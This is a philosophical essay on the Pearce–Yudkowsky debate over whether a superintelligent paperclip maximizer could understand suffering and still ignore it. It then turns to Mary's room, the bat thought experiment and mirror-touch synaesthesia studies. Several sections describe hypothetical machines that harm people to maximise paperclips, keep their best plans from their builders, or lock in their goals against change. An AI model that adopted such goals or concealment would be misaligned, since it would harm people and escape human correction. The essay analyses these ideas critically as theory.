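Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this directly in 2013. Their argument started from an example in *Decision Theory FAQ* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013), a LessWrong guide to the standard theory of rational choice for newcomers. In the example, Jane is choosing a meal at a restaurant she doesn't know. The monkfish will be wonderful if the chef is good and terrible if the chef is bad, while the hamburger will be edible either way. Since the hamburger is better than going hungry whoever is cooking, it would be irrational for her to order nothing.

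In the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, Pearce objected that Jane was irrational to order the hamburger too, because she had ignored the cow, whose preference not to be harmed was much stronger than hers for a burger. Another reader replied that people on LessWrong used "rationality" to mean getting what you want and believing what is true, and that neither determines what you should want.

Pearce then compared the meal with a night out. If Jane keeps drinking even though she knows she'll badly regret it tomorrow, she puts a weak preference ahead of a strong one because the weak one is nearer. He thought she made the same mistake about the cow. A commenter called GloriaSidorum pointed out that Jane would suffer the hangover herself, whereas it was the cow whose throat would be slit. Pearce drew on Parfit in reply, who doubted that a lasting self ties a person to her own future in any deep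 way. If Jane has no such self, she is wrong to treat tomorrow's Jane as specially hers and the cow as nothing to do with her.

This argument does little against the paperclip maximizer, even if it works for the cow. Pearce accuses Jane of an egocentric bias, of treating her own point of view as the centre of the world. The maximizer has no such bias. A commenter called CCC wrote that it would accept its own destruction and become "a martyr for paperclips" if more paperclips would result. It would destroy anyone else for the same reason, so it is already impartial between itself and others.

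Yudkowsky thought the real disagreement was about moral truth. He agreed that happiness is better than paperclips, and thought this was true, not a matter of taste. But he denied that a moral truth motivates every mind that knows it. Machines that maximise paperclips would "know damn well" that they were making people unhappy, but would carry on because that fact isn't about paperclips.

Pearce's later account of this position is wrong. In the 2020 chapter, he traces the paperclip scenario to the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He says the institute assumes value judgements have no truth-conditions (nothing that would make them true or false), so any choice of final goal is arbitrary. But Yudkowsky had told Pearce in 2013 that his own moral beliefs did have truth-conditions. He did deny that moral truth compels every mind.

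### The paperclip addict

Pearce tried to imagine from the inside how anyone could value paperclips above everything else. He started with a human being. One could implant electrodes in his brain's reward centres, condition and indoctrinate him, and promise him 72 virgins in the afterlife. The result would be a fanatic who felt the sublime "paperclippiness" of paperclips as well as scoring outcomes by how many they contained.

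Pearce then said that the fanatic could be cured with drugs that block dopamine and the brain's opioid receptors, which would make paperclips seem as dull to him as they do to us. A sufficiently intelligent fanatic would learn this from neuroscience and realise that paperclips had seemed valuable only because his brain tied them to pleasure. But agony feels terrible without being about anything else, so no discovery about the brain could show the sufferer that it had only seemed bad.

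This may well be right about people, but a commenter called Sarokrae replied that it wasn't what Yudkowsky was talking about. The addict values paperclips as a means to a feeling, so moving the electrodes would change what he is devoted to. Yudkowsky's machine doesn't pursue paperclips for the sake of a feeling. It selects for more paperclips, and would use pleasure only if that led to more of them.

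Pearce had supposed that Yudkowsky meant a "full-spectrum" paperclipper, which understood what pain and pleasure are like from the inside. Such a mind would need a pleasure-pain axis in at least one of its parts, and it would apparently have a second axis of reward for paperclips. Pearce asked how the two could coexist. He wondered whether a mind could grasp unbearable agony and still find it more rewarding to add another paperclip, and what "rewarding" could even mean without hedonic tone. He said he wasn't after an "empty definitional victory" but was struggling with the idea.

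A commenter called wedrifid told Pearce that the machine has only the paperclip axis, that it could model a creature with the other axis if doing so produced more paperclips, and that it would indeed choose the extra paperclip. The commenter added that "rewarding" is a loose human word for how the machine ranks futures with more paperclips higher.

Pearce focused on the word "could". He argued that a machine that could understand agony but hasn't is still ignorant. Someone building a perpetual motion machine would stop if he grasped the second law of thermodynamics, and Pearce thought a paperclipper consumed by agony would stop too. Wedrifid instead compared the paperclipper to a microchip engineer who could learn about analytic cubism if somebody paid her to. I think wedrifid's comparison is closer.

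 The inventor stops because his machine will never run, so he is failing by his own standard. The paperclip factory runs perfectly well.

### A machine that only counts paperclips

Yudkowsky asked Pearce by what mechanism the fact that something hurts would override any mind's design and change what it does. He said this would have to happen at some stage in the mind's operation, and then described a machine with no such stage.

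It has a model of the world, which it builds by starting with a preference for simple hypotheses and updating on what its sensors report. The model predicts what would follow from each action open to it. The machine counts the paperclips in each predicted future, allows for uncertainty by averaging, and takes the action with the highest count. If N is the number of paperclips that will exist and a is an action, it chooses

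$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[\,N \mid a\,]$$

which means the action that makes the expected value of N as large as possible. It treats changes to its own code as further actions and chooses among them in the same way. Nothing in the procedure refers to pleasure or pain. Yudkowsky didn't even want to call it a maximiser of utility, in case readers took utility for something that ought to obey rules of its own, such as not being arbitrary.

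The description is an idealisation, because no computer could consider every hypothesis or action. A real machine would have to approximate. One commenter suspected that any mechanism serving as a utility function would feel pleasure and pain, since human brains do. Another replied that the same reasoning from evolved creatures to designed ones would suggest that humanoid robots will have toenails. A comment thread could not settle the question, but Yudkowsky's argument can hold either way, because any feelings the machine had would affect its choices only if something connected them to the paperclip count.

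### Is there anything left to understand?

Pearce accepted that this was a clearer picture, and asked what would happen if such a machine stumbled on consciousness. He thought this would be the most momentous discovery the machine could make, and questioned how it could learn what torture is like without changing its goal. Anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture, he said, "simply hasn't understood it". He also suggested that a machine that discovered bliss might trade all the paperclips in the world for more of it.

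Another commenter reversed this argument, saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood the ineffable appeal of paperclipping. If understanding an experience obliges you to act on it, then a human who fully understood a creature that found paperclips wonderful would have to start making them.

Pearce has a better answer to this than participants in the thread recognized. He doubted that any feeling of value could exist apart from the pleasure-pain axis. His addict does feel that paperclips are wonderful, but on Pearce's account, someone who understood the addict completely would see that this feeling came from pleasure. They would then have a reason to give him pleasure but not paperclips. The symmetry fails if Pearce is right that all felt value comes from the pleasure-pain axis, but his evidence comes only from animals on Earth.

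Yudkowsky began his own reply with "Aargh!" and argued that the machine could understand happiness fully without feeling any. It could know exactly how a human brain represents happiness, how much a person would give up for it, and why philosophers write papers about how hard it is to describe. Nothing a happy person did or said would surprise it. In his view, knowing something means narrowing down the ways the world might be, and the machine would have narrowed them as far as anyone could. A commenter called Kawoomba noted that a detailed enough model of a sufferer might itself suffer, but the machine could prevent such a model from affecting its choices.

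On this account, a feeling like happiness is partly an instruction to the brain to seek more of it. When people look inward, they can't recognize the instruction and feel only a mysterious pull. When they imagine another mind understanding happiness, they imagine it feeling the same pull. Yudkowsky said he had made this mistake himself until 2003. He added that if understanding a mind required obeying its instructions, Pearce couldn't understand a sentient paperclip maximizer without becoming one.

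Pearce raised a real difficulty for the idea that happiness is an instruction. He said that disabling the brain's dopamine system and stimulating its opioid receptors directly can produce bliss without desire. Yudkowsky replied, with less confidence than usual, that the memory of heroin still makes people want more of it, and that a mind with no desires might not be happy even if we imagine it would be. But the example is also a problem for Pearce, because if a mind can feel bliss without wanting anything, a machine might learn what bliss is like and not want to spread it.

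### Three meanings of "understand"

One commenter noticed that people in the thread were using "understand" in three senses. Understanding someone in pain could mean being able to model and predict them accurately. It could mean knowing the quale, or what their pain is like. Or it could mean doing both and sympathising with them. The commenter first wrote "empathise" for this last sense, then changed it because people use that word both for knowing a feeling and for caring about it.

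The commenter granted that ordinary usage might include knowing the quale, but thought that including sympathy stretched the word too far. Someone could know everything another person was feeling and still not care. Another participant cited psychopaths as real examples of understanding without concern.

Yudkowsky claims only that the machine could predict. Pearce replied in the thread that prediction wasn't what he meant. He thought that understanding a bat requires knowing what echolocation is like, and that you could have all the outside facts and still not know. But this argument is only about knowing the quale. To conclude that the machine would change its goal, he also has to show that knowing the quale leads to sympathy, and his argument is that an agent without sympathy can't really have known the quale.

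### A million paperclips

A numerical example shows more clearly what this last step has to achieve. Suppose the machine is choosing between two plans. Plan A yields 1,000,000 paperclips and causes 500 units of suffering. Plan B yields 900,000 paperclips and causes no suffering. We have no instrument that measures suffering in units, but the argument doesn't depend on how we measure it.

A machine that counts only paperclips chooses plan A. Now let w be the number of paperclips it would give up to prevent one unit of suffering. It will switch to plan B only if

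$$1{,}000{,}000 - 500w < 900{,}000, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 200$$

Suppose w is zero and we improve the machine's knowledge of the suffering by giving it brain scans, diaries, and a perfect forecast of every scream. Plan A still scores 1,000,000 and plan B still scores 900,000.

Better knowledge can change the choice of a machine that already gives suffering a little weight. If w is 30, plan A scores 985,000 and the machine chooses it. If the machine then discovers that plan A will cause 5,000 units of suffering rather than 500, the plan's score drops to 850,000 and the machine chooses plan B. A machine with w at zero could make the same discovery and still choose plan A.

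It might also choose plan B without caring about the suffering. If the suffering would provoke a strike that reduced output by 150,000 paperclips, plan A would yield only 850,000. An observer might then think the machine was kind, until it found a way to prevent strikes and switched to plan A.

Pearce holds that a machine that truly understood suffering would also give it weight. If the machine's w stays at zero, he would say, it has recorded the number 500 without understanding what the number represents. Yudkowsky holds that the weight depends on how someone designed the machine, and that no amount of information about suffering will supply it.

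Pearce needs the machine to do more than give suffering some weight. At 150 paperclips per unit, it cares about suffering and still chooses plan A. CCC made a similar point about a hybrid mind with both axes: if it valued paperclips a million times more than pleasure, its feelings would hardly affect what it did. Pearce admitted that he was "floundering" over how such a mind would choose. His best guess was that nature has only one scale of value, on which paperclips count for nothing unless somebody enjoys them. A mind that saw this would choose plan B if it gave suffering any weight at all. But understanding would then have to make paperclips stop counting for the machine, as well as making suffering count.

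### Three questions of fact

Yudkowsky also tried to show how much Pearce would have to deny. Someone who rejects the orthogonality thesis, he said, must hold that a superintelligence couldn't do the following:

1. Predict how many paperclips would result from a given action.
2. Search for plans that would lead to unusually many paperclips if someone followed them.
3. Predict which possible minds would be good at these three tasks, and find designs for them.

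He called these "purely epistemic" feats, because they only involve finding things out. A kindly scientist might work on all of them out of curiosity. But once a machine has the answers, an engineer can connect it to motors so that it carries out the best plan it finds, and the result is a paperclip maximizer.

A commenter observed that this resembled an older argument that anyone who can build an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, can act on its answers. Yudkowsky preferred his own version, since an opponent could always say that the oracle would convert to true morality and refuse to help, but would find it harder to say that a superintelligence couldn't know something. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky's version was better but thought it also needed to show that people could get the knowledge out of a general AI in a usable form. That seems right, because a machine that knows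 the best plan might not reveal it.

Another objector suggested that Pearce could accept the feats and still defend his position. Reasoning really well about paperclips might require a very broad understanding of the world, and a mind with that understanding might not keep such a narrow interest. The need for breadth is plausible, since paperclip production depends on metallurgy, politics and much else. But the two sides were arguing about whether broad knowledge changes a narrow goal, so the objector can't assume that it does.

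Pearce's most promising option is to deny that the machine could perform the first feat wherever making paperclips depends on people. A machine can work out how to mine an asteroid without knowing much about minds, but it may have to persuade investors to pay for the rocket. On his view, then, the machine would be brilliant at engineering and poor at negotiation and deceit. GloriaSidorum asked what an agent that can feel what others feel does better than one that can only measure and calculate. A commenter called whowhowho, who often took Pearce's side, answered that knowing why people act helps you predict what they would do in new circumstances. That is true, but the machine in Yudkowsky's account also knows why people act, because it knows how their brains produce their behaviour.

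### Could learning change the goal?

Whowhowho had another argument, which doesn't depend on people being hard to predict. To make as many paperclips as possible, the machine has to learn a great deal. It can't restrict itself to useful knowledge, because it doesn't know what will be useful until it has learned it. Sooner or later it will investigate experience, perhaps by giving itself some. What it finds might change its goal, and the change may be irreversible.

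GloriaSidorum asked why the machine wouldn't avoid dangerous lessons. In GloriaSidorum's example, someone offers Gandhi the *Necronomicon*, a fictional book of magic that might help him do more good but would probably turn him evil, and he would surely leave it shut. Whowhowho replied that the machine, unlike Gandhi, doesn't know in advance what a lesson will do to it, and that it would never get better at making paperclips if it refused to learn anything risky.

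Other commenters had stronger replies. One said that to keep its goal from drifting, a machine could first study how to build a mind with a fixed final goal, and then build one to replace itself. Another distinguished a machine's working goals from the standard it uses to rank them. A machine that plans to mine a mountain will drop the plan when it learns that an asteroid holds more iron. Its plans change constantly as it learns, but it can judge them all by how many paperclips they would produce.

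The same side admitted that keeping values stable is a real problem for machines that modify themselves. So whowhowho was right that we can't assume a paperclip maximizer would stay one. But instability helps Pearce's case only if the goal changes in a particular direction. Learning might move w from 0 to 300, and the machine would then choose plan B. It might equally leave w unchanged, replace paperclips with staples, or make w negative, so that the machine sought out suffering. Anyone who says that learning would make the goal kinder has to assume that knowledge of agony and bliss would motivate the machine in the way Pearce says.

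An objector added that if engineers had to take special steps to protect the machine's goal, then it isn't generally true that rational agents' goals are independent of their intelligence. That's fair, but Bostrom claimed only that high intelligence can be combined with such a goal. A single stable design would be enough to prove him right and to produce the paperclips.

### Where the dispute is about words

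The commenter ArisKatsaris told whowhowho that their disagreements seemed to be purely linguistic, and this is true of much of the thread. If "understanding" suffering includes sympathy, a machine that tortures people for paperclips doesn't understand suffering, and Yudkowsky could agree without changing any of his predictions. The same goes for "superintelligence", since Pearce told wedrifid that a machine ignorant of other minds' experiences was "not superintelligent in any sense I can recognise".

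Whether an unfeeling machine can predict and manage people as well as a feeling one is a question of fact. Yudkowsky argued that we can model anything made of parts by modelling the parts. If that's correct, such a machine is possible in principle, but he didn't estimate how much computation it would take. Pearce thought it would take more than any real computer could perform, but he offered no measurement either.

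It is also a substantive question whether a mind could know agony from the inside and give it no weight. One commenter split this into two questions: whether anyone could undergo anguish without wanting it to stop, and whether a mind must undergo anguish to know all the facts about creatures that do. Pearce's case depends on answering no to the first and yes to the second.

Even if Pearce is right about both, his argument applies only to machines that feel. Elsewhere in the thread, he distinguished minds that have a pleasure-pain axis from hypothetical paperclippers that don't. He expected rational minds with that axis to phase out suffering. He still found a superintelligent paperclipper hard to make sense of, but said that if one was feasible and even probable, the orthogonality thesis was "most likely true". So for machines that feel nothing, he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether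 anyone could build one that was capable enough.

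## The bat and the blind rationalists: does understanding require experience?

Pearce thinks an unfeeling machine would be ignorant however much science it knew, and his 2012 chapter contains two thought experiments about that kind of ignorance. In one, bats have evolved opposable thumbs, a language as rich as ours and advanced technology, but still find their way by echolocation. Pearce asks how we could understand such minds or measure their intelligence.

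If we wore a device that turned echoes into pictures or sounds, we would experience pictures or sounds, which may be nothing like what bats experience. Pearce thinks we would need neurons like a bat's. Some philosophers expect silicon chips that did the neurons' job to produce the same experience, while others think the chemistry inside the cells matters too. Pearce says we can find out only by experimenting on ourselves.

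Pearce considers bats an easy case because they are fellow mammals that evolved to sense their surroundings by echolocation. Researchers could in principle re-engineer their own bodies to echolocate and then compare their experiences. Most possible kinds of experience are harder cases because no creature has ever used them to get information.

The other thought experiment is about a tribe of excellent reasoners who have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and he is convinced that they are profoundly important. He can't point to anything the others could check, so he either sounds psychotic or falls back on calling the visions "ineffable", and the others are unimpressed. Pearce says that we, who can see, know the drug-taker is right.

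Pearce believes that we are all in the tribe's position. People blind from birth don't live in darkness or notice that sight is missing, and we don't notice what we are missing either. We have words like "blindness" and "deafness" for the lack of senses that other people have. He thinks we need millions more for the lack of experiences that nobody has, and that no improvement in reasoning would supply those experiences.

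The story is convincing that the rationalists don't know what seeing is like, but less convincing that they are missing something important. Vision matters to sighted people largely because they use it to find out where things are, and the drug-taker learns nothing about his surroundings from his visions. If the rationalists wanted to know what was over the hill, they could discover light with instruments, as physicists discovered radio waves, and build a camera that described the view aloud. Pearce also holds that all importance comes from pleasure and pain, which blind people know as well as anyone. If the drug-taker told them that the visions were the happiest hour of his life, they would know what he meant. A machine that had never felt anything would be less able to understand him.

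### The argument in steps

Pearce's reply to the sceptic about drug states is also his argument from these cases to superintelligence. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Every experience is a physical state. (Pearce assumes this provisionally.)
2. So experiences are objective features of the world, each with a place and a time, and a complete science must explain them.
3. A superintelligence can't be constitutionally ignorant of a basic feature of the world.
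4. So a superintelligence must have access to experience.

An agent is constitutionally ignorant of something if the way it is built stops it from gathering information or reasoning about it, which is much worse than not having studied it yet.

The argument still needs the premise that an agent can't gather the relevant information about experience unless it has experiences. Astronomers learn about stars without being stars, and a machine might learn about pain without feeling it. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, explains why the premise is hard to assess. It seems plausible that to know what an experience is like, people must have had it, and also that they must know an answer to the question "what is it like?", but these two ideas are in tension.

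### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

The bat comes from *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that an organism is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that organism. He chose bats because they almost certainly have experiences but perceive the world very differently from us. Nagel wanted to know what being a bat is like for the bat, but someone who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does.

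He also reversed the example. Intelligent bats might learn more about the human brain than we ever will and still be unable to form any idea of what it is like to be us. They would be wrong to conclude that being human isn't like anything in particular, because we know what it is like. So there may be facts that some minds can never grasp.

This is much of what Pearce needs, but Nagel didn't conclude that minds with such gaps are unintelligent or claim that the gaps would affect what they could do. He also doubted that having experience implies anything about how an organism behaves.

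The philosopher Frank Jackson published the other famous example in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She has all the physical information about colour vision, including how light from the sky leads people to say "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information isn't physical and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

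Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) found that 82% of the people they surveyed thought that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports. Knut Nordby was a real scientist somewhat like Mary, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision but could not see colours at all.

Mary's ignorance doesn't stop her from predicting what people will say about colours. Herbert Feigl had made this point explicitly in 1958 with an imagined Martian who feels no compassion or piety. The Martian can predict everything people do at a ceremony for the war dead, including the words they speak, but has no acquaintance with the feelings involved. Yudkowsky told Pearce that knowledge is the ability to predict, and by that definition the Martian lacks no knowledge.

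Pearce needs Mary to be ignorant in her room, because that would show that formal knowledge isn't enough. But he can't accept Jackson's conclusion, since his own argument assumes that experiences are physical states. Other physicalists have the same problem and have developed several accounts of what happens to Mary when she leaves.

### Gaining an ability

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities but no new information. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he used the example of Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread. Nobody learns what it tastes like from lessons, he argued, because knowing the taste means being able to recognise it, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily say whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis credited the reply to Laurence Nemirow,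 who had worked it out in a 1979 dissertation.

Lewis compared people to a device that stores and reasons about information, and also makes a template of each pattern it encounters so that it can recognise the pattern later. Given a full description of a new pattern, the device can answer questions about the pattern but has no template for it. When it encounters the pattern, it makes the template and gains the ability to recognise the pattern, but no new information.

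If Lewis is right, an unfeeling machine need not be ignorant of any feature of the world, and Pearce's argument fails as he wrote it. Pearce could restate it in terms of abilities, because Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence concerns what an agent can do, and an agent that lacks an ability might score lower. But the abilities Lewis describes mostly concern one's own experiences. A machine that never tastes anything has no tastes to recognise, and it could predict its own choices by running a copy of its program. Lewis also says only that his device needn't be able to make templates from descriptions, so a machine that could rewrite its own code might add that ability.

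Some philosophers think Lewis left something out. Earl Conee imagined a woman called Martha who is very good at visualising shades between ones she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red, which she has never seen, is midway between burgundy and fire red. She now has the ability to imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what it looks like. Raymont (1999) defended Jackson in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, partly by arguing that people can learn what an experience is like while first having it, before they have any memory of it. If these objections work, Pearce can still say that Mary was ignorant of something.

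### Knowing an old fact in a new way

Most physicalists who discuss Mary prefer to say that she gains knowledge when she leaves the room, but that it is knowledge of a fact she already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a man called John, who knows that John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he learns something, although he already knew where John was.

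On this account, Mary already knew about the experience of red as a brain state. When she leaves the room and sees red, she gains a phenomenal concept of it, a way of thinking about an experience that one can get only by having that experience. Both concepts refer to the same physical state, but nobody could tell this just by reasoning about the concepts, which is why Mary seems to learn a new fact.

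This reply fits Pearce's assumption that pain is a physical state, but it counts against his conclusion. If pain is physical, a machine with a complete physical description would already know about it and would lack only one way of thinking about it.

A missing way of thinking can still matter. If John has a train to catch in Amsterdam, he will look for the station in the wrong city. He needs to know where *he* is because he has to act from there. But a machine planning around somebody else's pain needs to represent who is in pain and what that person will do, and it can do that without thinking "this hurts".

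Pearce could answer, as Philip Goff did in 2017, that if a phenomenal concept reveals what an experience really is, Mary learns something about its nature that she hadn't learned from physics. This fits the view Pearce shares with Galen Strawson, that experience is what matter is in itself. The machine would then be ignorant of something basic, though in principle its predictions would be no less accurate.

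### Jackson changes his mind

Jackson later rejected his own argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that someone with enough physical information could in principle deduce what seeing red is like. He reasons that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes, and that we shouldn't hold opinions about our experiences that go beyond what the best theory of those causes requires.

He also explains why his original argument was so persuasive. Working out how things are related, or what role something plays, usually means gathering information from many places. A traveller who wants to know whether Chicago's weather is typical for the season, for example, needs a lot of records. Jackson thinks sensory experience gives us this kind of information about ourselves all at once, and so easily that we mistake it for information about a simple inner quality that physics leaves out.

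This is the worst of the three replies for Pearce because, if it is right, a sufficiently knowledgeable machine could work out what agony is like without feeling any. He could still say that working this out would take too long. If experience is a quick way of getting information, an agent without it might need an enormous calculation to get the same result. But Mary's case gives us no way to estimate how much computation would be needed.

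Jackson adds that it was always a mistake to say that people must have had an experience to know what it is like, since a false memory of it would be enough. But a woman with an implanted memory of red can presumably call the colour to mind, which is itself a kind of experience. A machine that felt nothing could store the same record but could not call the colour to mind, so Jackson's point supports the case for machine understanding less than it may seem to.

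Other philosophers doubt that we can trust our intuitions about Mary. Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that she would know too much to be fooled if someone showed her a blue banana as her first coloured object. Daniel Stoljar thinks we may be ignorant of physical facts that would let her deduce what colours look like. Nobody has had complete physical knowledge of colour vision, so it is hard to be confident about what such knowledge would leave out.

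### How much experience is enough?

Suppose Pearce is right that understanding an experience requires having it. Humans can't echolocate as bats do, and Pearce calls us "incorrigibly ignorant" of minds that work by echolocation, but nobody thinks this makes us unintelligent. Yet he also writes that an agent can't be intelligent while constitutionally ignorant of a fundamental feature of the world. If every kind of experience is a fundamental feature, no human is intelligent. If only experience in general is, a machine could meet this requirement by having a single feeling of any kind.

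A more sensible threshold would allow for degrees of understanding. *Knowing what it's like* (*Philosophical Perspectives*, 2023) argues for such degrees, holding that Lewis had some knowledge of what Vegemite tastes like even though he never tried it. Nagel made a similar point in a footnote. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. So Pearce could require an agent to have some experience and be able to extend it by imagination. People would meet this requirement, but a machine with no experience would not.

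But this version conflicts with Pearce's claim that kinds of experience can be as different as sight and hearing. If a drug state has nothing in common with ordinary experience, years of seeing and hearing won't help anyone imagine it.

Pearce might instead judge an agent by whether it could come to have the experience. We can't echolocate like bats now, but we might one day give ourselves the neurons for it. A digital machine could also grow living neurons and connect itself to them, and Pearce expects people to join chips to brains. Even if the neurons did the feeling rather than the machine, a person who gave herself a bat's neurons would also depend on the new tissue. If rebuilding counts for her, Pearce needs another reason why it shouldn't count for the machine.

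Distance isn't the only obstacle to Pearce's ideal of a mind that understands every possible perspective. He himself cites a physical limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits on all the information in the accessible universe, which he uses to dismiss infinite computers. Suppose that possible minds differ in n independent yes-or-no ways, so that there are 2ⁿ of them. The limit is soon reached:

$$2^{399} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{120}$$

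With only 399 such differences, a list that gave each possible mind a single bit would not fit in the accessible universe.

An ideal mind wouldn't need a list of experiences if it had a general method for working out what each one was like, just as people who can add don't memorise every sum. Pearce hopes that we will eventually map all experiences onto the mathematics of physics, which might provide such a method. But an unfeeling machine could also have a formula that specified what each physical state was like. If a mind couldn't understand the formula without having had the experiences, the ideal mind would have to go through them one at a time, and there would be too many.

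So the requirement makes more sense as an ideal than as a threshold. We can still rank minds by how close they come to it, and a mind that knew both sight and echolocation would come closer than ours. But people and machines would both fall far short, and we couldn't tell from the ranking which could outwit the other.

### When ignorance limits what an agent can do

Engineers can build sonar without knowing what echolocation feels like. A blind man who steps in front of a car lacks information about the car, and a device that announced traffic would give him that information without teaching him anything about what seeing is like. When people say that a missing sense limits someone, they usually mean that the person lacks information.

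A fairer test of Pearce's claim would compare two agents with the same sensors, memory and computing power, only one of which has experiences. If the unfeeling agent did worse at some task, its ignorance would be a practical limitation. Of the tasks Pearce has in mind, exploring consciousness is the one where it would most likely do worse. The feeling agent could find out whether a newly invented state of mind is pleasant by trying it, while the unfeeling agent would have to give it to somebody else and ask. This would make no difference to a paperclip maximizer mining iron, but it could be a serious handicap in designing new kinds of happiness.

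Pearce asks what an unfeeling superintelligence would think researchers were doing when they spent their lives investigating consciousness. If it knew as much about brains as Mary does, it could predict what the researchers would write next. The examples of the bat and the tribe provide no evidence that this calculation is beyond any real machine, or that the two agents couldn't exist because experience performs computations that digital hardware can't match. Pearce may still be right about either claim.

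### Drugs as a research method

Pearce calls for a "post-Galilean science of mind", in which researchers alter their own brains and observe how their experience changes. Drugs are currently the most practical tool for this. They change the brain's chemistry and produce experiences unrelated to the person's surroundings, which a theory of consciousness must also explain.

He is interested in electrodes for a similar reason. Stimulating one group of brain cells makes a person see a colour, while stimulating another produces a snatch of music or a feeling that everything is hilarious. The cells look much alike, and a scientist who had only the recordings would not know which experience went with which group unless somebody had the experience and reported it.

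Pearce's method requires only that someone in the study can feel, and that person needn't be the scientist. A blind researcher could run the whole study with sighted volunteers, and an unfeeling machine might do the same. Pearce can reply that neither would know what the volunteers' reports were about, but his method still requires less than he requires of a superintelligence.

The reports are a bigger problem. Children learn the word "red" because they and their parents can look at the same tomato. People who take a new drug have no shared object to point to, so they can't be sure they are using a word for the same thing. The drug also affects the mind that describes the experience. If an electrode can make everything seem hilarious, a drug can presumably make everything seem profound, so the tribesman's conviction is poor evidence that his visions matter.

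Having an experience doesn't tell a person whether others have the same one. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white world for a room of randomly coloured objects. She now knows what red and blue look like, but she can't tell which of them other people see when they look at the sky. The tribesman is in much the same position, because if a sighted traveller talked about blue, he wouldn't know which part of his visions she meant.

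Pictures can sometimes help. On the blog Qualia Computing, a reader argued that Deep Dream, a program that fills photographs with hallucinatory patterns, already explores altered states. The reply was that the software experiences nothing but can help people reproduce what such states look like. This works only for visual effects and sighted viewers, so it would not help the blind tribe.

Nagel suggested a more general approach, an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of experiences in terms that would make sense even to beings who couldn't have them. He thought people could explain much more about seeing to someone blind from birth than they do now, although they would eventually reach "a blank wall".

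The blind rationalists could start by giving ten volunteers the same three drugs under code names, keeping the volunteers apart, and asking each which drug's visions differed most from the others. If the volunteers were only guessing, all ten would choose the same drug about once in 20,000 trials. The rationalists would have to rule out other clues, such as one drug causing nausea. But if the volunteers kept agreeing, the tribe would have good reason to believe that the visions had a structure, and further comparisons could map it.

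## The mirror-touch synaesthete: does shared feeling make people kinder?

Even if the blind tribe mapped the drug-taker's visions perfectly, they might treat him no better than before. Pearce's argument depends on understanding making people kinder, and his main living example is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone touched feel the touch on their own body. If you cut yourself, Pearce writes, a mirror-touch synaesthete who sees it is liable to feel a stab of pain as sharp as yours, and is just as liable to feel your pleasure. He says this makes deliberate unfriendliness, in effect, "biologically impossible", and he calls the condition a "tantalising hint" of how a full-spectrum superintelligence would represent other minds.

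Unlike many of Pearce's other examples, mirror-touch synaesthetes exist, so psychologists can study them using questionnaires, experiments with money, and videos of people in pain. If feeling what others feel does stop them from being cruel, then at least one kind of mind combines understanding with concern, and it's more plausible that a superintelligence would too.

### Testing for a touch that is only seen

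Mirror-touch synaesthetes say that when they watch a hand stroke somebody's cheek, they feel the touch themselves. Most people feel nothing, although the sight activates some of the brain areas that respond to touch on their own skin. Banissy and Ward (2007) tested the synaesthetes' claim in *Mirror-touch synesthesia is linked with empathy*. They showed volunteers pictures of touch while tapping them on the cheek, and asked them to report only the real taps. A synaesthete might feel the pictured touch on her left cheek while the experimenter tapped her right. When the two touches were in different places, synaesthetes found the task harder than other people did and were more likely to report taps on both cheeks.

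Two years later, *Prevalence, characteristics and a neurocognitive model of mirror-touch synaesthesia* (Banissy, Cohen Kadosh and colleagues, 2009) gave the first published estimate of how common the condition is. About 10% of the students said yes to a single question about it, but the researchers confirmed it in only 1.6% of all the students.

Laboratory checks need special equipment, so Ward, Schnakenberg and Banissy designed an online test in *The relationship between Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia and Empathy* (2018). People watch 14 short clips of a finger or the tip of a knife touching a woman's face or hands, and those who feel a touch in at least seven count as synaesthetes. By this standard, 2.1% of 283 undergraduates had the condition. Li, Hao and colleagues used the same clips and cut-off in *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* (2022), but found rates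 of 6.3% among 915 students in Britain and 13.1% among 298 in China. They suggest that Chinese culture separates self and others less sharply, and that Chinese people more often express emotions as bodily sensations, but neither idea would explain why the British figure was three times the earlier one.

Suggestion may explain some reports of mirror touch. Lush and colleagues (2020) found that people who respond strongly to imaginative suggestions, such as being told that an arm is getting heavy, are more likely to report it. The feelings could still be real, but some people may have them partly because the situation leads them to expect such feelings.

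Researchers have two main explanations of the condition. According to the threshold theory, everyone's brain mirrors the touches they see, and in synaesthetes the mirroring is strong enough to reach awareness. According to the self-other theory, synaesthetes have trouble separating their own bodies from other people's. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a systematic review from 2024, supports the first theory with evidence that stimulating the brain's touch area can produce mirror touch in ordinary people, but notes that both theories could be true. Maister and colleagues (2013) found evidence for the second. After watching videos of a stranger's face being touched, synaesthetes were more likely to mistake an even blend of that face and their own for a picture of themselves.

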